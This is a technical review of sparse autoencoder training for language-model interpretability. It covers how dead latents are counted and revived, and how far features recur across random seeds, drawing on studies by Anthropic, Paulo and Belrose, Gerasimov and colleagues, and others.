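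Anthropic reported that ghost gradients left very few latents dead and gave results as good as or better than resampling at the same number of live latents. The method roughly doubled the compute required, but the team still considered it worthwhile because more than half the latents in very large SAEs could be dead even with resampling.

A month later, Anthropic disclosed a bug in its code that had marked every latent as dead for an initial stretch of training, so the ghost term acted on all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss (reconstruction error plus L1 penalty, without the ghost term) worse. Some of the benefit had apparently come from the term's effect on ordinary latents early in training, not from reviving dead ones. The team also wrote that ghost gradients had helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in first tests on larger models, and that it did not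 understand well when or why they worked.

The GPT-2 post had a different bug. Its code applied ReLU before the exponential, so a dead latent with a raw match of −1.4 got an activation of exp(0) = 1, with no gradient to raise its raw match. The dead counts still looked good because the dictionary had shrunk from about 50,000 latents to 25,000, and smaller dictionaries have fewer dead latents. Using the same L1 coefficient at every layer may also have lowered the counts, since it makes the penalty effectively weaker in layers with larger activations (see the previous section). The share of live latents rose from 80% at the first layer to 100% from the seventh layer on.

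In March 2024, Anthropic reported that several earlier interventions no longer helped meaningfully after other changes to its training, including bug fixes, and it added notes to its January and February posts saying that its views on ghost gradients had changed. By April, it used neither ghost gradients nor resampling, because fewer than 1% of its latents were dead and neither method had lowered the loss. Its new recipe used the decoder norm penalty described in the previous section, set the encoder's starting weights equal to the decoder's, and raised the L1 coefficient gradually from zero over the first 5% of training.

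### Tied initialisation and AuxK

Tied initialisation starts each latent's encoder vector parallel to its decoder vector, then lets the two change independently. Each latent therefore starts out detecting the same direction that it writes, so its output is more likely to reduce the error from the first step. This probably makes the latent more likely to stay active under an L1 penalty or TopK selection.

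Gao and colleagues combined tied initialisation with an auxiliary loss called AuxK. AuxK flags latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens and takes the ones with the largest raw matches, typically 512 of them. It uses these to reconstruct the main SAE's remaining error e. If ê is that second reconstruction, the total loss becomes

L + (1/32)‖e − ê‖²

AuxK adds only about 10% to the computing cost. With both measures, 7% of latents were dead in the 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4.

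Tied initialisation can change which directions an SAE learns. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs with different seeds on images of handwritten digits. Adding both tied initialisation and a unit-norm decoder raised the share of latents with a decoder vector close to one in another run (cosine similarity above 0.7) from 3.6% to 48.3%. The two changes were made together, so we can't tell how much of the increase is due to tied initialisation. Under a stricter test that also compared encoder vectors, the share rose only from 0% to 1.7%.

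AuxK cannot revive every dead latent, because its usual form also applies ReLU, and a latent with a negative raw match gets no gradient through it. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK mainly prevented new deaths. As strong latents shrink during training, places open up in the top k for other latents, but some latents also fall below zero, which AuxK helps prevent. Latents that start below zero can't revive until the offset c learns the average activation, and AuxK did not noticeably speed that up. In synthetic tests with γ of 30 or more, the dead share settled at 75–90% even after 2 million training steps.

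*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) replaces the ReLU in AuxK with a version that has a small slope below zero, so that latents with negative inputs also get a gradient. When the activations' mean causes the dead latents, centring the activations before training is simpler. On ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of training without any fix, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none with centring.

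### The count depends on the definition

A latent that fires on one token in 5 million has a 67% chance of staying silent for 2 million tokens and a 14% chance of staying silent for 10 million. It would probably count as dead under Anthropic's January 2024 threshold but alive under Gao and colleagues'. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on synthetic data, finds that the latents classed as dead in some very sparse SAEs still fire, but too rarely for the paper's detection window to catch.

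*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) requires at least 100 firings in 1.31 million tokens. Its TopK SAEs have 8,192 latents and were trained on Pythia-70m, a small language model, with both tied initialisation and AuxK. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) counts latents that never fire on its training texts or queries. Its SAEs have 9,216 latents and were trained on vectors that each represent a whole text. The figures in the last column come from training without AuxK.

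| k | Lim and colleagues: below the floor | Lim and colleagues: never fire | *Explanations that Transfer*: never fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.7% | 0.17% | 29.4% |
| 128 | 10.6% | 1.4% | 14.1% |
| 256 | 78.6% | 69.3% | 4.1% |

The two studies show opposite trends in deaths as k grows. A larger k lets more latents fire on each token, so we might expect fewer deaths, as in the last column. On Pythia-70m, however, k = 256 is half the length of the activation vector, and Gao and colleagues found that when k gets close to that length, latents become dense, firing on a large share of tokens. The roughly 2,500 latents that fired at all at k = 256 must have been active on about 10% of tokens on average, compared with 0.8% for those that fired at k = 64. This density may partly explain the opposite trends, but neither study tested it.

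Differences in the number of live latents can distort comparisons between SAEs. Lim and colleagues found that at k = 256, 3.4% of all latents recurred in runs with other seeds, compared with about 16% of live latents. Dead latents therefore explain some of the low figure, but 16% is still far below the 64% at k = 64. Naihin and Stambler found clear differences in dead latents between SAE designs when they trained without AuxK for 50 million tokens. With AuxK and 500 million tokens, the gap at the same layer was only 1.9%.

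Jedryszek and Crook count a latent as alive if its encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.1, whether or not it fires. By this test, all 16,384 latents in one of their Pythia-70m SAEs were alive, compared with 1,699 when they added a penalty on the size of the weights. But tied initialisation starts every latent at a cosine similarity of 1, so a latent that never fires and receives no updates could keep that value and count as alive. The weight penalty would shrink that latent's weights to zero.

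Their comparison may therefore involve different kinds of latents as well as different numbers. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn much the same features as the penalised one, but they left testing this to future work.

### Are revived latents as good as the others?

No published study appears to have compared revived latents with latents that never died in the same SAE, either on interpretability or on recurrence across seeds. A team would need to record which latents were revived during training and compare them with latents that never died and fire about as often. *Explanations that Transfer* reports that AuxK cut the number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 at k = 64, but leaves the effect on retrieval quality to future work.

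Rare firing alone does not show that a latent is bad. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) finds no correlation between how often latents fire and how well a written description predicts their activity. One of its clearest latents, for a raised half of the diaphragm, fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples.

The closest evidence on quality comes from Simon and colleagues, who compared whole dictionaries. On synthetic data, the average similarity between learned and true features was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without it. But their SAEs avoided most deaths from the start, so we can't judge from this how good revived latents are. They also tried scaling each activation vector to a standard length on ESM3. This reduced the share of dead latents from about 75% to 20%, but the SAE captured fewer biological concepts than the one trained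 without scaling.

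## Do two training runs that differ only in the random seed find the same features?

The random seed determines each latent's initial weights. Two SAEs trained on the same activations with different seeds can reach almost the same reconstruction error and still have very different dictionaries. How different they look depends partly on the criterion a researcher uses to match latents between the two SAEs.

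### Matching the latents of two SAEs

The latents in an SAE have no natural order. If we swapped the first and third latents of the small SAE in the first section, moving their encoder vectors, offsets and decoder vectors together, every reconstruction would stay the same. There is therefore no reason to expect latent 500 in one run to correspond to latent 500 in another, and researchers have to match latents across the two runs before comparing them.

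Matching starts from a table of cosine similarities between every latent in SAE A and every latent in SAE B. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in A with the most similar latent in B, so several latents in A can share a partner. One-to-one matching gives each latent in A its own partner in B and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity. Papers often call this Hungarian matching, after the algorithm that finds the best pairing without trying all of them.

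Suppose each SAE has three latents, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs A1 with B1 (similarity 0.95), A2 also with B1 (0.80), and A3 with B3 (0.40). One-to-one matching can use B1 only once. Its best pairing is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 (0.75) and A3 with B3, for a total similarity of 2.10. Giving B1 to A2 instead would lower the total to at most 1.50. If a match requires a similarity of at least 0.7, both methods match two of the three latents in A. If it requires 0.78, nearest neighbour still matches two, but one-to-one matches only one, because the similarity between A2 and B2 is too low.

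Both answers are correct because the two methods test different things. A1 and A2 may be two narrower versions of B1, in which case nearest neighbour correctly finds a close match in B for both. One-to-one matching tests whether the two dictionaries contain the same list of latents, and they do not. The nearest-neighbour result also depends on which dictionary we start from. Starting from B, the best similarities for B1, B2 and B3 are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.40, so at a threshold of 0.78 only B1 has a counterpart in A.

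EleutherAI, a research group, reported that one-to-one matching of two SAEs with 131,000 latents each took eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory. The time grows with the cube of the dictionary size, so matching takes about eight times as long when the size doubles.

Researchers also choose whether to compare encoder vectors, decoder vectors or both. Jedryszek and Crook report a nearest-neighbour score and a stricter one-to-one score that requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree. These two scores produced the very different figures in the previous section. Jedryszek and Crook also ignore the sign of the cosine, so two latents with opposite decoder vectors count as similar. This could overstate the agreement, because SAE activations cannot be negative and such latents therefore push the reconstruction in opposite directions.

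Some papers report the average similarity instead of the share of latents above a threshold. *PhysSAE* (2026), which trains SAEs on neural networks that solve physics equations, reports an average of about 0.35 after one-to-one matching across three seeds. An average like this could mean that every latent has a weak counterpart, or that about a third have near-identical counterparts and the rest have none.

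### Two runs on the same data

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) isolated the effect of the initial weights. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

They then matched the latents one-to-one twice, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They called a latent shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. The figure was almost the same when they used nearest neighbours instead, because for most latents the one-to-one partner was also the nearest neighbour.

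The similarities fell into two groups, one high and one low, which makes the distinction between shared and orphan latents less arbitrary. EleutherAI, where both researchers worked, explained in an earlier blog post that the threshold excluded over 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder matchings disagreed. The average similarity was 0.72 for latents whose matchings agreed and 0.33 for the rest.

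However, two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart. They are far more similar than two random vectors with hundreds of entries, but only about half of one vector's squared length lies along the other. A latent counted as shared is therefore not necessarily the same in both SAEs.

The largest SAEs in the study had 131,000 latents and were trained on a feedforward network (MLP) in Llama 3 8B. Those trained with different seeds shared only 30% of their latents. This may not be because Llama is a larger model, since the dictionaries were also four times as large and the training text was different.

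Paulo and Belrose next trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 58% chance of lacking a counterpart, independently in each of the other runs, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, would lack one in all eight. So a latent missing from one other run is much more likely than average to be missing from the rest. That 35% is about 11,500 latents per run, or roughly 100,000 across the nine runs, which is about three times the size of one dictionary.

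The share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as the number of seeds increased, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data significantly better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some latents would still appear in only one SAE no matter how many seeds a team used. But this extrapolation is based on only nine runs.

The version of Paulo and Belrose's paper published at ICLR in 2026 gives the same figures as their January 2025 preprint, 42%, 30% and about 35%. The earlier EleutherAI post gave 53% for what appears to be the same experiment with two seeds, and reported that 35% of latents were unique to one SAE with only three seeds, not nine. Paulo and Belrose do not explain the difference in the paper. The 11-point gap between two reports by the same group suggests that we should not treat 42% as a precise constant, even for this model and dictionary size.

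### Are the orphan latents noise?

Seed dependence matters more because some of the orphans appear to be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose asked a language model to describe latents from two of their SAEs, then use each description to identify which of 200 text samples activated the latent. Its average accuracy was 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. Latents that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored well.

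For example, one SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, with a score of 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague description that scored 0.56. In another pair, with a similarity of 0.97, both latents responded to adverbs of frequency such as "often". Paulo and Belrose deliberately chose contrasting examples, which illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is.

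They take such cases to mean that a single training run misses some interpretable features. But the second SAE might represent the same information with several latents, which one-to-one matching can't detect. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* similarly argues that unstable latents often occupy groups of directions that recur across runs. The next section discusses this argument.

The latents that fired most often tended to have counterparts in all eight other SAEs, and those that fired least often tended to have none. Between these extremes, many orphans fired more often than latents with counterparts in all eight, so firing frequency doesn't cleanly separate shared latents from orphans either.

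### Which training choices change the overlap

Paulo and Belrose varied the settings on Pythia-160M one at a time. Larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced the overlap between seeds, while longer training increased it. The result for k is consistent with the figures from Lim and colleagues in the previous section.

The result for dictionary size weakens the hope that a large enough SAE will find a complete list of a model's features. If larger dictionaries came closer to a single correct list, we would expect runs to agree more as dictionaries grow. Even when EleutherAI dropped the 0.7 threshold and counted a latent as shared whenever the encoder and decoder matchings agreed, more than 30% of the latents in an SAE with 131,000 latents were not shared.

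One possible cause of the differences between seeds is feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. For example, a latent for words starting with L might not fire on "lion" because another latent detects that word. Different seeds could absorb different cases and so produce different latents. EleutherAI's post suggested this, but Paulo and Belrose later argued that it isn't the main cause. Overlap between seeds increased with longer training, which tends to increase absorption, and decreased with larger k, which tends to reduce it. Only the effect of dictionary size fits the absorption explanation. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, although the existing test was designed mostly for the residual stream and may not work well on MLP outputs.

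The overlap between seeds was nearly constant across the middle layers of Pythia-160M and lower in the early layers and the last one. In GPT-2 and SmolLM (a family of small models), SAEs trained on MLP outputs agreed more across seeds than those trained on the residual stream, but this wasn't the case in Pythia, so where an SAE is trained in the model doesn't by itself predict how stable it will be.

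Overlap between seeds also depended on the sparsity rule. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty had more overlap than TopK SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose report that the difference between ReLU and TopK remained when they controlled for sparsity. They suggest that TopK may be less stable because its output changes abruptly when one latent replaces another among the k largest. They attribute seed dependence in general to the many local optima of the SAE loss (solutions that no small change to the weights improves). Different starting weights can lead to different optima.

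### The disagreement over ReLU SAEs

Earlier work had found SAEs to be much more stable. Paulo and Belrose cite *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) and *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) for the claim that SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds shared more than 90% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose suggest that these earlier SAEs were more stable because they were smaller and used ReLU instead of TopK.

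The size explanation doesn't fit Braun and colleagues' experiment well. The table compares it with the main experiment by Paulo and Belrose.

| | Braun and colleagues | Paulo and Belrose |
|---|---|---|
| Studied model | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M |
| Site | Residual stream | MLP output |
| Sparsity rule | ReLU, L1 penalty | TopK |
| Dictionary size | 46,080 | 32,768 |
| Training tokens | About 410 million | 8 billion |
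| What the seed changed | Initial weights and text samples | Initial weights only |
| Similarity | Nearest neighbour, decoder vectors | One-to-one, encoder and decoder vectors |

Braun and colleagues used a larger dictionary, although only about 26,000 of its latents were alive at layer 6. They trained on about a twentieth as many tokens, and changing the seed also changed the training text. Going by Paulo and Belrose's results, a larger dictionary and shorter training should reduce the overlap, and different text should hardly increase it. These differences make the stability of the ReLU SAEs more surprising.

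The remaining possible explanations for the gap are the model, the site, the sparsity rule and the similarity measure. The sparsity rule has the best support, because Paulo and Belrose compared the designs directly on GPT-2. The measure probably explains part of the gap too. Braun and colleagues report the distribution of nearest-neighbour similarities between decoder vectors, which is an easier test than requiring encoder and decoder matchings to agree. Because the tests differ, subtracting 42% on one from 90% on the other doesn't give the effect of the sparsity rule.

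Braun and colleagues also found that stability across seeds depends on the training objective. When they trained SAEs to preserve the language model's final predictions instead of reconstructing its activations, two different seeds produced quite different features. Adding a term for reconstructing the activations at later layers made the features similar across seeds again. Apparently many dictionaries can preserve the model's predictions about equally well, and the reconstruction terms rule out most of them.

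### When all the SAEs start from the same weights

Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. This matters for a 2024 study by Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, which reported positive results from using one-to-one matching to align features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2.

If SAEs trained on two different layers start from identical weights, latent 500 begins with the same vectors in both, and the two copies may stay close enough to match after training. A researcher could mistake this for evidence that the same feature persists from one layer to the next. Some real agreement is likely, since the residual stream changes only gradually between layers, but the comparison can't separate that agreement from the effect of the shared starting weights.

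Paulo and Belrose think the positive results likely depend on the shared seed, but they did not rerun the study. Retraining one of the SAEs with a new seed would test this. If the matches between layers remained about as good, the shared starting weights would not be the explanation. Sharing a seed can make sense if a team wants its dictionaries to line up, but it makes the collection unsuitable for measuring how reproducible the features are.

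### More data changes the dictionary more than the scores

Differences between runs can also come from the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four SAE designs on three language models using random samples of 5, 25 or 50 million activations, and compared each SAE with a reference trained on 500 million. They used the same definition of a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose.

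The table shows their results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Qwen3-8B. The three scores are for the SAE with k = 80. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best latent identifies a given concept.

| Training activations | Loss recovered | Automated interpretability score | Probing accuracy | Same partner in both matchings | Shared at 0.5 | Shared at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
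| 5 million | 98.4% | 0.852 | 70.3% | 66.1% | 7.3% | 1.1% |
| 25 million | 98.6% | 0.867 | 69.2% | 81.1% | 35.6% | 8.8% |
| 50 million | 98.6% | 0.867 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 49.5% | 18.2% |
| 500 million | 98.9% | 0.866 | 66.9% | Reference | Reference | Reference |

Fewer than one in ten latents in the SAE trained on 25 million activations closely match a latent in the reference, although a team that looked only at the three scores might conclude that this is enough data. On Gemma 2 2B, the proportion of shared latents rose from 2% to 29% for BatchTopK and from 28% to 47% for ReLU as the data grew from 5 to 50 million activations.

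Scores for removing unwanted knowledge from a model varied considerably with the amount of data, the SAE design and the sparsity, and more data did not consistently improve them. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the amount of data to suit the purpose. A small sample may be enough for reconstruction, but a claim about an individual latent needs a separate check that the latent recurs.

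The paper describes the number of optimisation steps as fixed and each activation as used only once. With batches of 2,048, 5 million activations give about 2,400 steps and 500 million give about 244,000, so it is unclear how both can be true. If the runs on fewer activations also had fewer steps, some of the change in the dictionary may be due to longer training, which Paulo and Belrose found increases overlap.

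The runs may also have shared their starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched latents, and in two of them the latent has the same number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). With independent starting weights, any one pair would have less than a 1 in 16,000 chance of sharing a number. If the runs shared a seed, this could partly explain the agreement between the encoder and decoder matchings, and SAEs with different seeds might agree less than those in the table.

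These results also complicate the claim that ReLU SAEs are more stable. At a threshold of 0.7, ReLU SAEs had more shared latents than BatchTopK SAEs on all three models, including Qwen3-8B with 50 million activations, where they led by 29.5% to 18.2%. But at a threshold of 0.5 on that model, BatchTopK led by 49.5% to 41.4% because it had more matches between the two thresholds.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a random sample and one trained on the full data will converge to the same dictionary, apart from the order of the latents, as the data grows. The proof needs four conditions:

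1. Both runs have the same underlying objective.
2. The average loss on the training data approaches the average loss over all activations.
3. Training gets close to the lowest possible loss.
4. All dictionaries with the lowest loss are the same apart from their order.

Similar reasoning would apply to two seeds. Paulo and Belrose's runs used the same objective and the same 8 billion tokens but still learned different dictionaries, so the third and fourth conditions are the ones likely to fail. Training may stop at different local optima, or several different dictionaries may be equally good. Better training methods could fix the first problem. In the second case, the loss itself doesn't determine which features to find.

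### Do matched latents do the same thing?

Two latents can write similar directions but fire on different tokens. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested what matched latents do in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors. The test has three steps:

1. Remove one latent's contribution at a chosen layer and record how the model's final output changes.
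2. Do the same with the latent's one-to-one match from an SAE trained with another seed.
3. Divide the squared difference between the two changes by the squared size of the first change.

A pair passed if the result was at most 0.25. For example, a second change with the same direction but half the size would barely pass. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and tested 2,560 matched pairs per setting. Between 12% and 70% passed, depending on the setting. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents or matched trained latents to those of an SAE whose decoder vectors stayed random.

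Decoder similarity alone was a poor guide. In one check, Li shuffled the encoder vectors among an SAE's latents and left the decoder vectors in place. Every latent then had a match with a decoder similarity of exactly 1, but none of the pairs passed.

Li also derived a formula for how much two latents' contributions differ at the layer where they are removed, using the same kind of ratio:

1 + r² − 2rcρ

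Here c is the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors, ρ is the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations across tokens, and r is the size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. For given values of c and ρ, the difference is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². It can be as low as 0.25 only if cρ is at least 0.87. If c is 0.7, the difference is at least 0.51 even when the two latents' activations are exactly proportional across tokens (ρ = 1).

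A pair that barely counts as shared under the usual 0.7 threshold therefore can't meet Li's limit at that layer. On the first set of test images, this measure mispredicted the outcome of the full test for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting. A simpler rule based only on encoder and decoder similarity was wrong for at most 3.4%, but it predicted a pass only when decoder similarity was at least 0.96.

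The right threshold also depends on the purpose. Leask and colleagues used thresholds to judge whether a latent from a larger SAE would add new information to a smaller one. They chose 0.7 for GPT-2, where latents below it tended to improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction, and 0.4 for Gemma Scope. These thresholds separate new information from repeated information but, unlike Li's test, do not establish that two latents are interchangeable.

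Li's pass rates may not carry over to language models. Each SAE also trained on relatively little data, at most about a million distinct tokens from 4,000 images, reused many times. If vision models behave like the language models in Ghosh and colleagues' study, training the SAEs on more images would make their latents match more closely, and more pairs might pass.

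## Which features fail to recur across seeds, and can training be made repeatable?

Comparing two SAEs shows how many latents they share, but a latent missing from one of them may still appear in most runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues trained enough SAEs to estimate how often each latent recurs, then examined the latents that rarely do.

### Reappearance probability

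They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. Every SAE saw the same billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They chose one SAE as the anchor and compared it with the other 95. A latent reappears in another SAE if that SAE has any latent whose decoder vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. The estimated reappearance probability is

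p̂ = (number of other SAEs with a match) / 95

A latent with a match in 38 of the 95 SAEs therefore has a p̂ of 0.4. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 (91 or more matches) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (four or fewer).

The average p̂ was about 0.75. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller, separate group recurred in almost none. In the main comparison, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The remaining 38% include latents that recur very often, since even 88 matches out of 95 is not enough to count as stable. The paper also gives 45% and 8% for what appears to be the same model, layer and dictionary size, so these shares are approximate.

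The average p̂ is also the share of latents we expect to match in a single other run, so we can compare it with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. Some of the gap probably comes from their stricter test, which also compares encoder vectors, and some from the different model and site.

As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

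### What unstable latents respond to

Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to how words are spelled. A typical description of an unstable latent was 'the substring "Tor" at the start of words', while one stable latent responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. In a test with 50 latents from each group, GPT-5 used only the descriptions to tell the groups apart and was 88% accurate.

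Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much each group matters by removing latents from the reconstruction. In each of ten random draws, they removed either N stable latents or 4N unstable ones, to make up for the unstable latents firing less often. Removing the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance, while removing the stable ones reduced it much more. They found the same pattern in GPT-2's next-token loss when they put the altered reconstructions into the model.

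Stable latents fire only about 2.4 times as often as unstable ones, so removing four times as many unstable latents more than makes up for their lower firing rate. However, the test averages over all tokens, so an unstable latent that fires on one token in a thousand could matter a lot for that token and hardly affect the average.

### The same subspace with different axes

Unstable latents could be noise, or different descriptions of something that every run finds. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues looked at the subspace that the unstable decoder vectors span, meaning all the directions those vectors can combine to form.

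GPT-2's activation vectors have 768 entries. Effective rank, an estimate of how many independent directions a set of vectors uses, was about 450 to 500 for unstable latents and about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. The main directions of the unstable latents in one SAE accounted for the unstable latents in another almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. The subspace therefore recurred even though the individual vectors did not. However, this subspace has over 450 of the 768 dimensions, so sharing it is a much weaker form of agreement than sharing a latent.

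To see how this can happen, suppose that part of a model's activity lies in a plane and is spread evenly over every direction in it. One SAE learns three latents for this plane, with decoder vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Any point in the plane is a positively weighted sum of at most two of these vectors. For instance, (0, 1) is about 0.58 × (1, 0) + 1.15 × (−0.5, 0.87).

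A second SAE learns the same three vectors turned by 60 degrees: (0.5, 0.87), (−1, 0) and (0.5, −0.87). It can reconstruct (0, 1) as 1.15 × (0.5, 0.87) + 0.58 × (−1, 0). The two SAEs have the same loss, because the data look the same from every angle and the encoder and decoder vectors turn together. But the closest vectors from the two sets have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so by the 0.7 rule no latent in either SAE reappears in the other, although both cover the same plane.

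Gerasimov and colleagues tested this mechanism on synthetic data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 unrelated features almost perfectly. The latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of about 0.25 and matched the true features poorly, but the subspaces they spanned were more similar across seeds than random subspaces are.

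There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply a result from sparse coding about when a dictionary is unique. TopK SAEs that reconstruct the same data perfectly must all learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the latents, if the data are varied enough and any 2k decoder vectors are linearly independent (none of them is a combination of the others). Without that independence, two different combinations of k latents could produce the same vector. The guarantee fails in the example above, because three vectors in a plane can't be independent, and it also fails for the 20 synthetic features. It doesn't strictly apply to real SAEs either, since they never reconstruct perfectly.

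### Does instability mean that the features are not real?

Seed dependence has led some researchers to doubt that SAEs find a model's true features. Paulo and Belrose treat an SAE's latents as a useful way of breaking up activations, not as a complete, universal list of the model's features.

The synthetic test shows that instability can arise even when the data contain real individual features, since the SAEs did not consistently learn the 20 features in the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered these features by taking data points with exactly one active unstable latent, adding that latent's output to the SAE's remaining error, and clustering the results. This relied on knowing how many features lay in the plane, so it would not work directly on a language model.

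This argument shows only that an unstable latent isn't necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues built the shared plane into their synthetic data, and they say they have not proved that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way. The argument also doesn't support claims about individual unstable latents, because if many sets of axes describe a subspace equally well, a label on one axis reflects which set the SAE happened to learn as much as it reflects the model.

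The evidence for stable latents is better. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. Automated descriptions of latents could still score highly on this model, so those scores wouldn't have revealed that it had learned nothing. But a latent can also recur because every run shares the same training objective. For example, one encoder direction recurred across seeds in early SAEs, possibly as a by-product of the L1 penalty. Recurrence shows that the data and the objective together determine a latent, but a separate test is needed to show that the model uses it.

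### Predicting stability from one run

Training 96 SAEs to check one dictionary takes a lot of compute. Lim and colleagues tested whether measurements from a single run could predict which latents recur. They trained TopK SAEs with three seeds on Pythia-70m and used the same 0.7 threshold for decoder vectors. A latent was stable if it had a match in both other SAEs and unstable if it had a match in neither.

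Their predictor is a logistic regression on six statistics of each latent:

- how often it fires
- its average activation when it fires
- how much the reconstruction error grows without it
- the length of its encoder vector
- its encoder offset
- its neighbour crowding, which is the average cosine similarity between its decoder vector and the ten closest decoder vectors in the same SAE

The predictor's AUROC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing gives 0.5. At k = 64, the six statistics together reached 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone. Crowding was the best single statistic, at 0.816. At k = 256, where few latents recur, all six together reached only 0.708.

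These scores overstate how well the method would work on an arbitrary latent, because Lim and colleagues left out latents that matched in only one of the other two SAEs. The labels are also coarse, since a latent that reappears with a true probability of 0.7 would match in both SAEs, and count as stable, about half the time. In a check with five seeds, predictions did not get worse, and the AUROC of crowding alone rose from 0.812 to 0.857.

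A predictor fitted on Pythia-70m worked almost as well on larger models of the same family. The table compares its AUROC on each target with that of a predictor fitted on the target's own labels.

| Target model | Fitted on Pythia-70m | Fitted on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.846 | 0.852 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.819 | 0.831 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.772 | 0.823 |

These figures come from rescaling each statistic by its average and spread on the target model, which needs no labels. Without rescaling, the AUROC on GPT-2 was 0.414, worse than guessing, because one statistic varied 142 times as much there as on Pythia-70m and dominated the prediction. Predictors also transferred weakly between amounts of training. One fitted on SAEs trained on 50 million tokens scored 0.697 on SAEs trained on a billion.

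Lim and colleagues found that isolated latents recur less often than latents in crowded regions. They had expected the reverse, reasoning that every seed must find an isolated direction, while a crowded region leaves room for different choices of axes. One possible explanation is that crowded regions hold important concepts that attract latents in every run. Another, which follows from the subspace account, is that a crowded region contains so many directions that some latent in the other SAE will pass the 0.7 similarity threshold by chance. In the plane example, a turn of 30 degrees instead of 60 would give latents that point in different directions a similarity of 0.87, so they would count as the same.

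They ran two controls against the idea that crowding predicts chance matches:

- They rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps its latents equally crowded but destroys any real correspondence with the other. Crowding then predicted at chance level, 0.501.
- They checked whether matched latents fire on the same tokens. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The correlation was highest, at 0.95, for the most crowded tenth of latents.

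The second control is good evidence that crowded matches are real. But all of Lim and colleagues' SAEs were trained on the data in the same order, which probably makes them easier to match, and the team did not test whether matched latents have the same causal role in the model. The result need not contradict Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents use fewer dimensions, because crowding compares a latent with its ten nearest neighbours, while effective rank describes how a whole group is spread out.

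### The SAE design affects repeatability

Changing the design is one way to get more repeatable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues compared designs on GPT-2 at similar sparsity. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
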